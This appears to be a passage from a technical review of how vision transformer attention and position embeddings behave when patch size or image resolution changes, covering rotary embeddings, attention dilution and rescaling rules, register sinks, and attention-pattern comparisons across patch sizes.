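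Models that mix patch sizes in one sequence have to relate two grids on the same image. *Accelerating Vision Transformers with Adaptive Patch Sizes* (2025) assigns positions to the smallest patches and samples from those positions for larger ones. *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer* (2026) computes positions from a patch's centre and its zoom level, so that a large and a small patch with the same centre have different positions.

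### Rotary embeddings

With rotary embeddings, the model adds no position vector to the token. Each head instead rotates its queries and keys by angles that depend on where their tokens are. Take two numbers from a query and treat them as a point in a plane. For a query in column n, the head rotates this point by nθ, and for a key in column m it rotates the corresponding point by mθ. The pair's contribution to the attention score is then proportional to

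cos((n − m)θ + φ)

where φ depends on the unrotated query and key. Only the difference n − m matters, so the head works with the distance between two tokens and not with their absolute positions.

Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, count columns and rows in whole numbers. In their basic version, half of the pairs encode columns and half encode rows. A head in a Base model has 64-number queries and keys, which gives 16 frequencies per direction:

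θ = 100^(−t/16), for t = 0, 1, …, 15

The fastest pair completes a turn in about 6 tokens, and the slowest would need about 470. Two columns are at most 13 apart on a 14-wide grid and at most 27 apart on a 28-wide grid. The fastest pair makes two full turns within 13 columns, so larger distances bring it back to angles covered in training, while the slow pairs reach new ones.

In practice, rotary embeddings work well when the resolution doubles. Heo and colleagues trained Small models at 224 pixels and tested them at 448. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 77.6% with a learned table, but was 80.9% at both sizes with a rotary version whose learned frequencies can also encode diagonal offsets. The accuracy of Fuller and colleagues' rotary model also stayed level at 448 pixels. Heo and colleagues found a larger gap between the learned table and the rotary version on coarser grids. At 96 pixels (a 6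 by 6 grid), the learned table gave 35.4%, the rotary version 55.7%, and the two combined 58.5%.

Fuller and colleagues chose a new frequency base for each image size, raising it from 100 to 250 at 448 pixels. In the formula above, this leaves the fastest pair unchanged and makes the slowest about 2.4 times slower. Short offsets therefore still span roughly the same number of tokens, while long ones come closer to spanning the same fraction of the image. *ExtraVAR* (2026), a paper on image generation, notes that rescaling every position by one factor instead preserves the coarse layout but compresses the fast pairs too much when the factor is large. Even with the new base, the rotary model scored below the learned table at 1,024 pixels.

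*DINOv3* gives each patch normalised coordinates between −1 and 1, whatever the size of the grid. *Scaling Self-Supervised and Cross-Modal Pretraining for Volumetric CT Transformers* (2025), which applies a similar scheme to 3D scans, gives the angle as 2πr/P for a coordinate r and a period P. A finer grid therefore makes the steps between neighbouring tokens smaller but produces hardly any angles beyond the training range.

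During training, *DINOv3* also stretches or shrinks the box by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. The coordinate difference between neighbouring tokens therefore varies fourfold, so no fixed difference reliably identifies the next token. *Growing to See* (2026) trains a Large model with DINOv3's public ImageNet recipe, using normalised coordinates but no random scaling. Heads in two models labelled DINOv3 could therefore respond differently to a new grid.

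Rotary embeddings do not keep absolute position out of the tokens. According to *What DINO saw* (2026), DINOv3 uses them ostensibly to stop position from leaking into its features. Yet *INSID3* (2026) finds a stronger absolute-position signal in DINOv3 than in DINOv2, which uses a learned table of position embeddings. When *INSID3* compared a point in one image with the patches of another, DINOv3's features were highly similar for patches at the same location, regardless of what they showed. Removing the position signal made DINOv3 considerably better at matching corresponding parts of objects but hardly helped DINOv2. *INSID3* suggests that the position scheme may contribute to this difference, though the two models also differ in size and training.

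Rotary embeddings remain a common choice. *ViT-5* (2026) uses them in models trained at 224 pixels and reports no noticeable loss in performance up to 512 pixels, while DeiT-III, which has a learned table of position embeddings, declines quickly. *ViT-5* also cautions that rotary embeddings alone may leave out absolute position cues that harder visual tasks need.

### Which head counts as the same head

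Suppose a head in a B/16 model attends one token to the left on a grid 14 tokens wide. With 224-pixel images, that token is 16 pixels away. Suppose the model then gets a grid 28 tokens wide and the head's weights stay the same.

In normalised coordinates, the centres of neighbouring tokens are 2/14 = 1/7 apart on the old grid and 1/14 apart on the new one. If the head's score peaks at a difference of 1/7, its target is the next token on the old grid but two tokens away on the new grid. With integer coordinates, the score peaks at a difference of one column, so the target is the next token on both grids.

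The distance in pixels also depends on how the grid became finer:

| | Original: 224 pixels, patch 16 | Smaller patch: 224 pixels, patch 8 | Larger image: 448 pixels, patch 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised: distance in tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Normalised: distance in pixels | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Normalised: share of image width | 1/14 | 1/14 | 1/14 |
| Integer: distance in tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integer: distance in pixels | 16 | 8 | 16 |
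| Integer: share of image width | 1/14 | 1/28 | 1/28 |

When the patch size halves and the image size stays the same, a given offset in normalised coordinates still covers the same distance, both in pixels and as a share of the image. The same offset in integer coordinates covers half that distance. When the image gets larger and the patch size stays the same, an integer offset covers the same number of pixels, while a normalised offset covers the same share of the image.

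Distance in pixels is a better criterion than distance in tokens for matching circuits that respond to the same image. Suppose the B/16 circuit for "zebra" uses a head that attends one token to the left to compare a stripe with whatever lies 16 pixels to its left. In a B/8 model, a head that attends two tokens to the left makes the same comparison. A B/8 head that attends one token to the left compares points 8 pixels apart, and for half of the tokens both points lie inside a single B/16 patch. The B/16 model can compare those points within one token, without an attention head, so the B/8 head may have no counterpart.

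Distance in tokens is the better criterion for questions about the architecture, such as whether every vision transformer develops heads that connect neighbouring patches. Walmer and colleagues' explanation for such heads is about adjacency between patches, whatever their size in pixels. By this criterion, a head that attends one token away in B/16 is the same kind of head as one that does so in B/8.

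Image generators offer some evidence that both kinds of distance matter. *ResDiT* (2025) runs two branches of attention when it produces images larger than those in training. One branch rescales positions to the training range, which keeps the overall layout coherent, and the other gives each region its own positions, which preserves local detail. *Phase-Aligned RoPE for Mixed-Resolution Diffusion Transformer* (2025) reports that rescaling positions by simple interpolation fails when one image contains both coarse and fine tokens.

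Real heads may follow neither row of the table. Fuller and colleagues averaged attention maps over 5,000 images and found two heads that attended to the area above a central token at 224 pixels, but to other areas on larger images. One head used learned relative biases, which the researchers interpolated, and the other used ALiBi, which measures distance in tokens. LookHere's directed heads kept their direction because the model's design fixes it.

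A circuit search can miss this kind of change. The zebra photograph and its inpainted copy have the same position embeddings, so activation patching leaves out edges that carry only position, just as it does those that carry only the grass. With rotary embeddings, position is applied within the attention calculation and has no edge of its own. Two circuits could therefore have the same edges even if a head in one attends to a patch twice as far away as its counterpart in the other does. To detect this, a researcher would have to measure each head's offset separately on both grids, in tokens and in pixels.

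## What happens to attention when there are more tokens

A finer grid can also change a head's behavior by increasing the number of tokens that compete for its attention. The head's attention weights sum to one for each receiving token, so a token whose score stays fixed gets a smaller share as the number of competing tokens grows. This effect, called attention dilution, would occur even if every new token had a perfect position embedding.

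### Deriving dilution from the softmax

A head turns scores into weights with a function called the softmax. If token j has score s_j, its weight is

p_j = e^(s_j) / (sum over all tokens k of e^(s_k))

Suppose one token leads n others by g, and the others all have equal scores. The top token's weight is then e^g / (e^g + n), and its odds against all the others together are

e^g / n

Suppose the top token in a B/16 model at 224 pixels is the class token, and the others are the 196 patches. The class token receives half the attention weight if e^g = 196, so its lead g must be ln 196, or about 5.28. If the same head runs on a 28 by 28 grid with the same lead, the odds fall to 196/784, or 1 to 4, and the class token receives 20% of the weight. On a 56 by 56 grid, which the model gets from an 896-pixel image, the odds are 1 to 16 and the share is about 6%. The class token would need a lead of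 8.05 to receive half the weight on that grid.

Unequal scores change these figures but not the trend. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if every score stays between fixed bounds m and M, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. No weight can exceed e^(M − m)/n, because a token contributes at most e^M to the sum and n tokens contribute at least n × e^m.

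### A multiplier that restores the odds

Multiplying every score by a number c before the softmax makes the lead cg and the odds e^(cg)/n. To restore the odds that the head had with n_train competitors, we need

cg − ln n = g − ln n_train

which gives

c = 1 + ln(n/n_train)/g

This derivation comes from Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, a preprint that compares it with a simpler rule, c = ln N / ln N_train, where N is the token count. The simpler rule does not require knowing g. The two agree when g = ln n_train, which is the case of a head that gave its top token half the weight. (N also counts the top token, but on these grids that changes the multiplier by less than 0.0015.)

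Heads with other leads need other multipliers. The table compares three heads, each going from 196 competitors to 3,136:

| Lead g | Share among 196 | Share among 3,136, same scores | Share among 3,136, log-ratio rule | Multiplier that restores the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.64 | 6.7% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2.05 |
| 5.28 | 50% | 5.9% | 50% | 1.53 |
| 10.56 | 99.5% | 92.5% | 99.97% | 1.26 |

The log-ratio rule restores the original share only for the middle head. The first head keeps about a quarter of its original share, and the last becomes more concentrated than it was in training, so no single multiplier for a whole model can suit every head.

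If the competitors have unequal scores, the exact multiplier lies between two values of the same formula. One value uses the top token's lead over the competitors' attention-weighted mean score, and the other uses its lead over the strongest competitor. Bruce proves this when a larger grid repeats the training scores.

### How attention spreads in trained models

Bruce tested eleven public ImageNet classifiers, all with 16-pixel patches. Six have learned position tables and a class token, three have rotary embeddings, and two have four registers each and average their patch tokens instead of using a class token. Bruce also tested DINOv2 with registers at three sizes and 15 small controlled models trained on a subset of ImageNet, covering five attention variants with three random seeds each. Bruce ran each model on images of the size it was trained on, then on larger ones that gave roughly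 two, four, eight and sixteen times as many tokens. For most classifiers, this meant going from 224 to 896 pixels.

There were two ways to supply the larger image. "Enlarged crops" stretch the 224-pixel picture, which adds tokens but no detail. "Resized originals" start from the original photograph and keep whatever detail it has.

The results are slopes of a quantity against the natural logarithm of the token or patch count. A slope of 1 means the quantity rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, each time the count doubles.

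| Quantity | Expected if scores stay bounded | Public models | Controlled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of attention over patches | 1 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Crowd log-sum | 1 | 0.77 to 0.91 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Top score | 0 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.30 |
| Register share, in log-odds | −1 | −0.78 to −0.35 | about −0.96 |

Entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention. It is zero when one token has all the weight and ln N when N tokens have equal weights. The crowd log-sum is the logarithm of the sum of e^s over the patches, and it measures how strongly they compete as a group. The log-odds of a share a are ln(a/(1 − a)). For the public models, the first three rows describe the class token's attention in the six classifiers with learned position tables and a class token, and the last row describes the five models with registers.

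Entropy rises almost exactly as expected, and the top score hardly changes in the public models. The crowd log-sum grows more slowly than the formula predicts. Its slopes of 0.77 to 0.91 mean that the sum grows 8 to 13 times when there are 16 times as many patches. The shortfall comes from the later layers. The slope is close to 1 in the first third of the network and between 0.57 and 0.83 in the last third. A calculation that assumes fixed scores should therefore be more accurate for an early head than for a late one.

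### Registers and other sinks

Attention weights sum to one even if nothing in the image is relevant to the receiving token. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on a sink, a token that adds little to the output. A register can serve as a sink.

Suppose a sink has score b and a value vector of zero, and let B be the sum of e^s over the patches. The weight on patch j is

e^(s_j) / (e^b + B) = [B / (e^b + B)] × [e^(s_j) / B]

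The first factor is the same for every patch and scales the head's output. The second is an ordinary softmax over the patches. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves the same equivalence for language models.

More patches make B larger, which increases the total attention weight on the patches. If a head puts 90% of its weight on the sink in a 14 by 14 grid, then with four times as many patches of similar score, the ratio of sink weight to patch weight falls from 9 to 2.25, and the sink's share falls to 69%. With sixteen times as many, the sink's share is 36%, and the patches' share has risen from 10% to 64%. A head that added almost nothing to the residual stream on the coarse grid may therefore add a good deal on the fine one. A circuit search could then find the head on the fine grid but not on the coarse one, although its learned parameters are identical.

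A stronger sink does not solve this, because the sink also has to lose when the image does contain a match. Bruce showed in an earlier technical report that the two requirements conflict once there are enough tokens. Suppose all patch scores lie between −τ and τ. We want the sink to get at least a share a when there is no match, and the matching patch to get more than a share w when there is one. No sink score achieves both beyond

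e^(2τ) × (1 − a)(1 − w)/w

patches. With τ = 5 and a target of 90% for both, the limit is about 245 patches. A 14 by 14 grid is within it and a 28 by 28 grid is well beyond it. The log-ratio multiplier removes the conflict if the sink's score exceeds every irrelevant patch's score by more than ln N_train and the match's score exceeds the sink's. Trained heads need not have such wide margins.

The measurements covered the heads that gave registers at least 10% of their attention at the training resolution. In the controlled models, whose registers have zero values, this share fell at nearly the predicted rate. It fell more slowly in public models, with slopes of −0.50 to −0.35 in DINOv2 and −0.78 and −0.64 in the two supervised classifiers. If a group of registers starts with half the attention and the token count grows sixteenfold, its share would fall to about 6% at a slope of −1, 10% at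 −0.78, and 27% at −0.35. In the four models where Bruce could separate the causes reliably, most of the slower decline came from slower growth in the competing scores, and the registers' own scores also rose slightly.

DINOv2's training included images of up to 518 pixels. Between 224 and 336 pixels, its register share barely fell, with slopes of −0.08 to −0.06. The steeper slopes appeared only above 518 pixels. Training on several grid sizes may have produced scores that adjust to the token count, but establishing this would require comparing it with a DINOv2 model trained at one size.

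In some controlled models, a gate outside the softmax scaled the head's output by a factor computed from the query. The gate's share hardly changed (slopes of 0.01 to 0.02), but a sink inside the same heads still lost attention. Two models with different sink mechanisms can therefore respond differently to the same change of grid.

### How much accuracy rescaling regains

DeiT-S, the Small version of DeiT, labels 79.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly at 224 pixels and 41.2% at 896 pixels. Multiplying all its attention scores by ln N / ln N_train, which is 1.52 at that size, raises the second figure to 60.0% without any training. Other models gain less:

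| Model | Training resolution | 16 times the tokens | Rescaled | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 41.2% | 60.0% | 49% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 33% |
| AugReg ViT-L | 85.8% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 5% |
| AugReg2 ViT-B | 85.1% | 53.4% | 55.8% | 8% |
| RoPE-Mixed ViT-B | 83.8% | 56.5% | 68.1% | 42% |
| ViT-Betwixt, 4 registers | 83.7% | 56.5% | 59.9% | 13% |

The two AugReg models are supervised networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and RoPE-Mixed is a rotary model. These figures are for resized originals, on which all eleven classifiers gained between 0.6 and 18.8 points. On enlarged crops, ten of them gained and AugReg2 ViT-B lost 0.8 points. No classifier returned to its training-resolution accuracy at sixteen times the tokens. The median recovery was 33% of the lost accuracy on originals and 23% on crops.

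Rescaling improves the rotary models, so it does more than compensate for interpolated position tables. The gains also don't come from a general benefit of sharper attention, because the best multiplier Bruce found at the training resolution brought no clear gain in accuracy there. In the controlled models at sixteen times the tokens, keeping that multiplier fixed gained 1.2 points, and the log-ratio rule gained 4.2 points more than that.

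The losses are much smaller with four times the tokens, when the grid grows from 14 by 14 to 28 by 28. At that size, DeiT-B scores 79.8% on resized originals, or 80.9% with rescaling. Attention can therefore spread a great deal before accuracy drops much, so a researcher who checks only accuracy could miss the change.

Rescaling does not restore the attention pattern the model had at its training resolution. In the controlled models, it undid only 17% to 26% of the rise in entropy. It also moved the class token's attention further from its 224-pixel pattern in all nine checkpoints tested. So higher accuracy is not evidence that the original circuit is working again. The accuracy gain did not depend on sinks. Controlled models with and without them gained similar amounts, and exempting the sink from the multiplier changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points.

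It is also unclear which heads produce the gain. In DeiT-S, rescaling only the local heads, which direct at least half of a patch's attention to its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, gained 15.1 points on enlarged crops, while rescaling only the other heads gained 5.8. The controlled models have almost no local heads but still gained about 5 points.

### Rival rules for the multiplier

Several other rules in use give quite different multipliers for the same grid. The table shows accuracy on enlarged crops at sixteen times the tokens, measured on images that Bruce had not used to choose the best constant. L is ln(N/N_train).

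| Rule | Multiplier | DeiT-S | DeiT-B | AugReg2 ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 1 | 31.8% | 60.1% | 46.6% |
| Square root of the log ratio | 1.23 | 46.1% | 65.4% | 52.8% |
| Log ratio | 1.52 | 53.2% | 67.5% | 46.6% |
| YaRN: (1 + 0.1L)² | 1.63 | 54.0% | 67.8% | 43.5% |
| FiTv2: √L, but at least 1 | 1.66 | 54.2% | 67.7% | 42.9% |
| Best constant for each model | 1.7, 1.6, 1.2 | 54.4% | 67.8% | 52.8% |

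YaRN is a method for extending the context of language models, and FiTv2 is an image generator. The square-root rule comes from *Training-free Diffusion Model Adaptation for Variable-Sized Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which assumes that scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ². This makes the entropy about ln N − σ²/2. Multiplying the scores by c multiplies the variance by c². Under the square-root rule, both terms grow in proportion to ln N, so by this formula entropy also grows but stays a constant fraction of its maximum.

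Across five public models, the best multiplier rose with the log ratio at an average slope of 0.945 (95% interval 0.635 to 1.266), while the square-root rule would give a slope of 0.454. Slopes for individual models varied widely, from 0.39 to 1.45. The log ratio was 1.24 points more accurate than the square root, but the interval, −2.87 to 4.87, includes zero. The result was clearer in the controlled models, where the log ratio was ahead in all 60 comparisons.

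The formula for c predicts that models with larger leads need smaller multipliers, and AugReg2 ViT-B, which has the largest median lead, did need the smallest. But the predicted values are too high. At sixteen times the tokens, the formula gives 2.10 to 2.59 for the five models, while the best constant multipliers were between 1.2 and 1.7. Preserving the top token's weight in a typical head evidently does not maximise accuracy.

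Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain why no single rule fits every case. They count the tokens whose scores lie within a gap t of the top score, divide the logarithm of that count by t, and take the largest result over all gaps. If the multiplier grows much more slowly than this quantity, the top tokens become indistinguishable, and if it grows much faster, one token gets all the weight. When all competitors trail by the same fixed gap, the quantity grows like ln n, which is the log-ratio rule. Other arrangements of scores give other growth rates. The best multiplier grew roughly as the square of ln n or a little faster in one language model, and roughly as the square root of ln n in another, which learned its multipliers in training. Heads within a vision transformer could differ in the same way.

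### Copied tokens and region-pooled attention

Entropy can rise without a head losing focus. Suppose every token in a sequence becomes k identical copies. Each weight p becomes k weights of p/k. The entropy and the crowd log-sum both rise by ln k, but the top score and the total weight on each image region stay the same, and the head's output does not change. Harmless copying like this would produce the entropy slopes of nearly 1, and Bruce warns that these slopes measure spread, not damage.

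A finer grid multiplies the patches but not the class token or the registers. Take a head that gives the class token 50% of its attention and the patch with a zebra's eye 30%, and replace each patch with four copies:

| Measure | One token per patch | Four copies per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 50% | 20% |
| Largest weight on a single patch token | 30% | 12% |
| Region-pooled attention on the eye | 30% | 48% |
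| The eye's share of all patch attention | 60% | 60% |

Region-pooled attention is the sum of the weights on all tokens that cover the same area of the image. It rises here because attention shifts from the class token to the patches. It would stay level in a head that puts almost no attention on the class token. The last measure stays level in both cases because it excludes the class token.

When there are m times as many patches, adding ln m to the scores of the class token and registers exactly corrects this loss of share. It multiplies their terms in the softmax by m, the same factor by which copying multiplies the patches' total. *TIDE* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives the same correction for image generators, where a fixed number of text tokens shares attention with a growing number of image tokens. The paper reports that sharpening alone restored the main subject of a picture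 but not other parts of the prompt, such as the background and style.

Bruce repeated each patch token sixteen times inside DeiT-S and changed nothing else, which lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. Enlarging the image to get the same number of patches lowered it by 48.0 points. Enlargement also changes what each patch contains and where the model places it, so most of the 48-point loss must involve those changes.

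With the ln m correction, four of seven public models gained 3.2 to 19.6 points on enlarged crops, and the other three lost 1.5 to 2.2 points. The largest gain was in AugReg2 ViT-B, which had lost only 4.5 points from copying. Restoring the share lost to copying therefore cannot account for the 19.6-point gain, and its cause is unknown.

### Comparing heads on two grids

A researcher comparing one head on two grids should separate its attention to special tokens from its attention among the patches. For the patches, the researcher can remove the special tokens' share, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, and sum them within each image region. The entropy of these sums does not rise merely because each patch has been split into several similar ones. The largest weight on a single token is a poor measure because in the zebra example it falls from 30% to 12%, even though the head's preference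 among image regions stays the same.

Log-odds are easier to compare than percentages for special tokens. Going from 196 to 784 patches with unchanged scores lowers a register's log-odds by ln 4, or 1.39. The added patches alone can explain a fall of that size, while a smaller fall suggests that the scores have also changed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) warns of a similar effect in language models, where an unchanged preference for the first token gives it a smaller share of attention in a longer text.

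Fixed cutoffs can also create false differences. Suppose a researcher labels a head a "register head" if it gives registers at least 10% of its attention. A head at 15% on the coarse grid would fall to about 4% on the fine one and lose the label.

Pooling by region assumes that the extra tokens cover the same scene. Padding an image with blank borders adds tokens that cover nothing of interest, and these can take attention from every region of the picture. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) describes this in vision-language models that process images at their original size. It illustrates the effect with images for which a model's answer changed from right to wrong, so the examples do not show how often attention spreads without causing an error.

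### Models trained on the finer grid

All of Bruce's main tests run a model above its training token count with its weights unchanged, so they show what happens to a B/16 model at 448 or 896 pixels, but not what a B/8 model learns at 224. A B/8 model has 784 patches throughout its training, and training can give the class token a lead 1.39 larger, enough to cancel the dilution. Training can also produce a different arrangement of heads and sinks.

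Language models offer some evidence that attention sinks depend on the context lengths used in training, an effect that running a finished model on longer text would not reveal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) varied which positions counted towards the training loss. The proportion of sinks stayed stable across maximum lengths as long as short contexts were included, but collapsed when only long contexts counted.

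The ln 4 adjustment is therefore a baseline for one model run on two grids, and should not be applied automatically to two separately trained models. If registers receive 30% of the attention in both a B/16 and a B/8 model, the shares already match, and correcting one for dilution would create a false difference.

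## Attention patterns in models trained with different patch sizes

Walmer and colleagues made the main direct comparison of attention in models trained separately on different grids, by extending their analysis of six B/16 models to 20 public models. All 20 take 224-pixel images, but their patches are 8, 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. The letters in the table stand for Small, Base, Large and Huge models:

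| Objective | Patch 32 | Patch 16 | Patch 14 | Patch 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | S, B | S, B, L | – | B |
| CLIP | B | B | L | – |
| DINO | – | S, B | – | S, B |
| MoCo v3 | – | S, B | – | – |
| MAE | – | B, L | H | – |
| BEiT | – | B, L | – | – |

The appendix gives 47 patch tokens for 32-pixel patches in one place, but its table lists a 7 by 7 grid, which makes 49.

Seven pairs of models in this collection have the same training objective and model size but different patch sizes. Four are supervised, two are DINO and one is CLIP. MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT have no such pair, which limits what the comparison can show about them.

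### Mean attention distance

Walmer and colleagues summarise each head by its mean attention distance, which measures how far across the image the head reaches for information. For a receiving token i, it is

Σ over patches j of [ a(i,j) × distance between i and j ]

where a(i,j) is the attention weight that token i gives to patch j. Averaging over all receiving tokens and many images gives one number per head. A low number means that the head is local, and a high number means that it is global.

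Counting this distance in tokens would make heads on fine grids look more global than they are. A head that attends evenly to the whole image has a mean distance of 3.6 tokens on a 7 by 7 grid and 14.6 tokens on a 28 by 28 grid. Walmer and colleagues therefore scale every grid to a square with sides of length 1, which gives such a head a mean distance of about 0.52 on both grids.

*Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Roy Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) includes code that converts attention distance from tokens to pixels by multiplying it by the patch size. For models that all take 224-pixel images, this is proportional to distance as a fraction of image width. The code also drops attention to the class token without rescaling the rest to sum to one. A head that gives the class token half its attention and spreads the other half evenly would score 0.26 of the image width, instead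 of 0.52 with rescaling. Two models could therefore differ on this measure only because their heads give different amounts of attention to the class token.

Patch size can still affect attention distances after they are divided by the grid width. For example, a head that attends to the next token along a row has a scaled distance of 0.14 in a B/32 model and 0.04 in a B/8 model.

The measure also ignores direction. A head that attends to the token above and one that attends to the token on the left get the same score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, similarly object that a single number per head averages out much of the spatial detail. They instead record how strongly patches attend to neighbours one step away, two steps away and so on. Averaging over a layer loses even more detail. A layer with six heads at 0.1 and six at 0.5 has the same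 average as a layer with twelve heads at 0.3, though no head in one layer resembles any in the other.

A head's reach also does not show how much the head matters. When Li and colleagues removed single heads, some removals considerably changed the output of the head's own layer but hardly affected the final prediction. They attribute this to later heads compensating for the loss.

### The order of local and global attention

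In all six B/16 models, many heads in the first layers are global, and the average attention distance then falls around layers 3 to 6. It rises again in the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3 models, whose last layers have only global heads. It stays lower in MAE and BEiT, which have both local and global heads even in their last layers.

Walmer and colleagues plotted the same averages for all 20 models against relative depth, so that layer 6 of 12 lines up with layer 12 of 24. Models trained with the same objective had curves of similar shape, regardless of model size or patch size. They concluded that the order of local and global processing depends mainly on the training objective, and that patch size has little effect.

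The evidence on patch size comes almost entirely from supervised, CLIP and DINO models, in which attention distance always rises in the late layers. The MoCo v3 and BEiT models all have 16-pixel patches, and the only MAE model with a different patch size has 14-pixel patches and is also larger. It is therefore unclear whether MAE and BEiT models would still have low attention distances in the late layers with 8-pixel or 32-pixel patches. Of these objectives, only MAE and BEiT have a training task that changes with patch size.

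Some apparent effects of the training objective could come from the training data. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul measured attention distances on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found more global attention in models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k than in those pretrained on ImageNet-1k. They also found less global attention in a B/16 model trained partly to imitate a convolutional network. CLIP's 400 million captioned training images differ from ImageNet in much more than labeling.

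Nguyen and colleagues provide a newer and better controlled comparison. They trained their own supervised Base models with 1-pixel and 2-pixel patches on 28-pixel ImageNet images. This gives grids of 28 by 28 and 14 by 14 patches, the same as 8-pixel and 16-pixel patches give on 224-pixel images. Accuracy was also close, at 76.1% and 75.7%.

In the last four layers, the two models had similar attention distances. Across the middle four, attention distance clearly increased with depth in the 1-pixel model but followed no consistent order in the 2-pixel model. The models differed most in the first four layers, where the 1-pixel model attended more to small groups of nearby pixels. These results agree with those of Walmer and colleagues for late layers but not for early ones.

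The early difference may be smaller between B/8 and B/16. A 1-pixel token holds three numbers, one for each colour, so the model needs attention to detect even an edge. An 8-pixel patch can contain a whole edge, and the patch embedding can respond to it before any head does.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured offset, the distance from each receiving token to the centre of its attention map. The first layer of the 1-pixel model attended to regions far from the receiving token. They suggest that attention in this layer can still be small and focused when measured by mean attention distance. But a head's mean attention distance cannot be smaller than its offset, because the average distance to a set of points is never less than the distance to their average position. The nearby and distant attention must therefore belong to different heads or layers, and an average over early layers would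 blend them.

### Offset heads

Offset heads, which attend to one side of each token, are the clearest case of a pattern that appears at every patch size. To find them, Walmer and colleagues shifted each patch token's attention map so that the token sat in the centre, then averaged the maps over 5,000 images. Without the shift, the average would mix tokens from all over the image and hide any common direction. The averaged maps of other heads showed attention only to the token itself, to a surrounding neighbourhood, or to a strip along a row or column.

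All 20 models have such heads, and some of the larger ones also have heads with diagonal offsets. In the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3 models, these heads typically occur only in the first three to six layers, while MAE and BEiT also have them in deeper layers. Walmer and colleagues show one example per model. For the supervised, CLIP and DINO Base models, every example comes from layer 3, whether the patches are 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide. They picked these examples from many, so the agreement is only suggestive, but layer 3 is a sensible place to start looking for counterparts.

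The maps measure offsets in tokens, so they show that every model connects neighbouring patches, but not that two models compare points the same number of pixels apart.

### Sparse repeating patterns

In the middle and late layers of the supervised and CLIP B/16 models, attention concentrates on a few patches in seemingly arbitrary places. These patches vary by image, but within an image the same ones stand out across heads and layers, for both the class token and the patch tokens. Walmer and colleagues call these sparse repeating patterns. In DINO and MoCo v3, the late heads instead attend to the main object. Photographers tend to center the object, so these heads' attention maps average to a blob in the middle of the image.

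The patterns are weaker in models with 32-pixel patches. In individual images, the supervised S/32 and B/32 models and CLIP B/32 also direct some late attention to the object. When attention is averaged over 5,000 images, the two supervised models still show clear signs of the patterns, but CLIP B/32 mostly shows centred blobs like DINO's.

A second measurement sets CLIP B/32 apart. Walmer and colleagues took the patches that received 60% of the class token's attention and measured how well they overlapped with a hand-drawn outline of the object, using the best head in each layer. In the other supervised and CLIP models, the overlap drops in the middle layers, where the patterns begin. In CLIP B/32 it stays much higher, even though a 7 by 7 grid can follow an outline only roughly.

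Walmer and colleagues suggest that the patterns may be a sign of overfitting, since the models with smaller grids show less of them, but this explanation has some problems. B/32 has about as many weights as B/16, so it has about as much capacity to memorise its training images. Walmer and colleagues also tested each model by labelling ImageNet images according to the 20 training images with the most similar class tokens. The supervised B/16 model reached 83.8% accuracy and B/32 reached 79.1%, so the model with the stronger patterns generalised better.

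High-norm outlier tokens could also explain the patterns. Darcet and colleagues found them in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III but not in DINO, the same division Walmer and colleagues found for the patterns. Outliers tend to occur at patches that closely resemble their neighbours, so their positions would look arbitrary and change from image to image. Once a token has an unusual vector in the residual stream, every later head computes the token's key from that vector, so many heads across layers could attend strongly to the same token.

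*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeated Darcet and colleagues' tests on smaller models. In OpenCLIP-B, a classifier given one outlier token was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for an ordinary patch token. In DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers, accuracy was 57.0% with the highest-norm tokens and 55.6% with the others. These results support the view that outliers hold information about the whole image in at least some smaller models.

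*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) follows the process through a CLIP L/14 model on a single image. In layers 9 and 10, a few "massive" tokens attend mainly to themselves and the class token. In layers 11 to 13, they receive a large share of the attention from all tokens. These layers are about halfway through the 24-layer model, roughly where Walmer and colleagues saw the patterns begin. *SinkPruner* (2026) gives more examples of spikes in the class token's attention coinciding with high-norm tokens, mostly in repetitive areas of the image.

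High attention does not always mean a high norm. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* found patches in DINOv2-L that dominated the attention map without having an unusual norm. Walmer and colleagues identified their patterns from attention maps alone, so a link to high-norm tokens is plausible but unconfirmed for their checkpoints. Attention sinks can also occur in far fewer heads than these patterns, which Walmer and colleagues saw in most middle and late heads. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a few heads in DINOv2-L show sink behaviour for nearly 80% of inputs, while the heads next to them never do.

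If the patterns do come from outliers on redundant patches, a coarse grid could weaken them. Using one patch for an outlier loses 2% of the image in a B/32 model but only 0.13% in a B/8 model, and a patch 32 pixels wide is less likely to nearly duplicate its neighbours. Patch size would then affect how strong the patterns are but not whether a model has them, because DINO B/8 has many redundant patches and still attends to objects. Measuring token norms in the supervised B/32, B/16 and B/8 models would be a simple first test. A stronger test would be to suppress, in B/16, the neurons that *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* identified as the source of the outliers. If this made B/16's attention resemble that of B/32, the two differences would probably have the same cause.

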